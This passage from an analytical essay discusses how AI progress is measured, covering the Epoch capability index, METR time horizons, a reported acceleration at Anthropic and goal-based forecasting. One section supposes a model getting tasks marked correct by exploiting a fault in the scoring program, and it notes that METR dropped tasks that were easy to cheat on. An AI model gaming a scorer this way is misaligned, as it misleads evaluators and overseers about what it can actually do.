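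A commenter reports that OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post, got the word count right. But the argument doesn't depend on any one failure. The author expects AI to become superhuman at group theory while it is still only moderately good at ordering pizza, which would make "human level" ambiguous even if every gap eventually closed.

Another commenter accepts all this and still defends the graph. The commenter argues that AI will probably go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, so one line describes the broad trend well enough. This seems right for a forecast about the next fifty years, where a difference of five years hardly matters. The line is little help to an employer deciding what to automate next year, who needs to know which abilities will arrive first. The five-year estimate also needs separate evidence, because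 the line assumes that the abilities will arrive close together.

### What a point on the Epoch index means

As of September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without this reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. Another Epoch AI analysis found that scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

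The size of a point is arbitrary, so the formula behind the index gives a better idea of a year's progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability improves by an average of about 0.6 units a year, before the conversion to index points. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, that multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect answers by about six, so a frontier score of 50% would rise to 86% in a year. With a slope of 1, it would rise only to 65%.

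The index is too imprecise to show changes of pace over a few months. Epoch's estimate for o1-mini is 136.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 133.0 to 138.0, a width equal to more than four months of progress. A forecast about an index also assumes that someone will keep its scores comparable over time, which may not happen. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, used a different index until November 2026, when a new version of that index re-scored only the newest models and so could no longer show progress since 2023.

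A faster rise in the index also doesn't mean that AI is improving faster at everything. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three focus on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding success.

### How METR's time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, divides the calculation into three steps. Researchers record how long human experts take over many tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time, and find the task length at which the chance is 50%. A standard curve for the second step is

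P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

where t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function that the Epoch index also uses.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.6. The model will complete half of the tasks that take a person 10 hours, 80% of those that take 2 hours and 20% of those that take 50 hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours. All of these figures are the time a person would need, and the model itself may work for only a few minutes.

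A time horizon is easier to understand than an Epoch index score because it is measured in hours. A horizon of 10 hours describes a kind of work, whereas a score of 155 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

But hours measure the task, just as dollars saved measured the outcome of the shopping rather than the shopper's intelligence. Multiplying the human time by ten does not always increase the difficulty for a machine by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If models improved at a steady pace, their horizons would grow quickly through the easier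 range, and then progress would appear to slow down.

### The latest horizons and their limits

METR released a new version of the chart in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach ten weeks after one year and about a hundred weeks after two.

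The growing difficulty of measuring capabilities affects every such extrapolation, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Long tasks are expensive to create and to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The trend also changed somewhat with the choice of tasks. Soon afterwards, METR reported that the best models had nearly exhausted even the enlarged collection.

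The horizon also depends on how testers treat cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 ten-hour tasks, completes 8 properly, fails 8, and gets the other 4 marked correct by exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

| Treatment of the 4 cheated tasks | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 10 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 6 hours |

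The horizons use the same curve as before, with β at 0.6. Each treatment is defensible for some purpose, but a forecaster who compares a horizon from the first row with one from the last will find that they differ by more than a factor of two for reasons unrelated to the model. METR removed some tasks in January partly because they were easy to cheat on.

The kind of task matters too. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that models succeeded much less often on the messier half of these tasks. METR's November tests included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than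 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam compares the benchmark with data from work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The horizon predicted from the Epoch index was almost nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap exists because a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses to set its human times. But even a tenfold correction leaves a prediction of about 53 minutes, more than three times the OpenAI figure.

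This is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job one can safely hand over. It is weaker evidence about the pace of improvement, because people tend to give a better assistant harder work, and the success rate in a company can then stay flat while the assistant improves.

### Whether progress has doubled in speed

In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure matters because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one.

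"Two years of progress" is a distance on a scale. Anthropic never reached the newest scores at the old pace, so we have to estimate how long that would have taken by extending the old trend beyond its data, and the estimate depends on the scale. The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that points are worth more or less at the top of the index than lower down.

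A sudden change in the rate of progress is easier to defend than a gradual one. Smoothly stretching or squeezing the scale changes the rates just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so a sudden doubling is still a doubling. But estimating a rate takes months of data, and by then the models have moved to a different part of the scale, where that factor may differ. We can check for this by looking at other companies, whose models pass the same scores at different dates. If their progress also speeds up at those scores, points are probably easier to gain there; otherwise, something has probably changed at Anthropic.

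A one-time jump in scores can also look like a faster rate of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Scores for several unreleased models make this explanation much less plausible.

The acceleration is easier to establish than its cause. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment about the cause.

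### Computing power as a local unit

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks intelligence may have units that work only locally, much as dollars are a reasonable, though incomplete, measure of wealth within one country at one time. He would compare closely related animal species by their number of neurons, and language models of the same general design, trained by the best current methods, by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. He doesn't claim that either measure could rank people, elephants and GPT-4 together.

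Computing power has a true zero and equal intervals, so one model can have ten times as much of it as another. As long as the methods stay the same, we can use it to rank models by intelligence, but ten times the computing power doesn't make a model ten times as intelligent. A forecaster can predict computing power from plans for chips and data centres, without testing any models.

The methods improve quickly. According to Ho and colleagues, developers each year need about a sixth of the computing power they needed the year before to reach a given capability. A unit of computation is therefore worth about six times as much each year. A model trained with ten times the computation of last year's would match one trained with about 60 times the computation using last year's methods, and a forecaster who counted only operations would miss most of the improvement.

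Anthropic's recent progress is an even clearer example. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The doubling that METR found would not appear on a chart of computing power. Barak's unit is useful for comparing models from one period, but it doesn't show whether developers are getting better at using computing power.

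### Forecasting with goals and actuators

Some conclusions about the pace of AI depend only on the order of models' scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. If one company's model matches a score that the best model reached six months earlier, the company is six months behind, and this remains true under any rescaling that preserves the order. A model may also beat its predecessor on everything we care about. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra was both more successful and faster, so we can call it better at this work without deciding how to weigh success against speed.

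"Human level" is harder to make precise. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This avoids a scale of intelligence, but "most" could refer to hours worked, wages paid or the number of occupations. The definition also doesn't mention actuators. A system that acts only through a computer can't lay bricks, however well it plans a building, so whether it qualifies may depend on how much economically valuable work is physical.

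For such a system, a forecaster could list goals and say what equipment the agent may use. These are invented examples.

| Goal | Actuators allowed | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| File a small firm's tax return | Web browser and the firm's accounting software | 19 of 20 returns need no correction |
| Move a shop's website to a new host | Web browser and command line | Under 10 minutes offline in 9 of 10 attempts |
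| Get a broken boiler repaired | Telephone and $500 | Heating works within three days in 9 of 10 homes |

A forecaster can attach a date and a probability to each row and later check whether the forecast was right. The forecast should also specify the harness, because it made a large difference to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

A list like this is most useful when someone has to decide about particular work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A manager at Epoch would learn more from those results than from a few more points on the index.

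The disadvantage is that success on a list is weak evidence of success at work that isn't on it. Developers can also train their models for a published list, just as they can for a benchmark. For a rough idea of how a new model will do on an untried programming task, a forecaster should still look at its score on the Epoch index.
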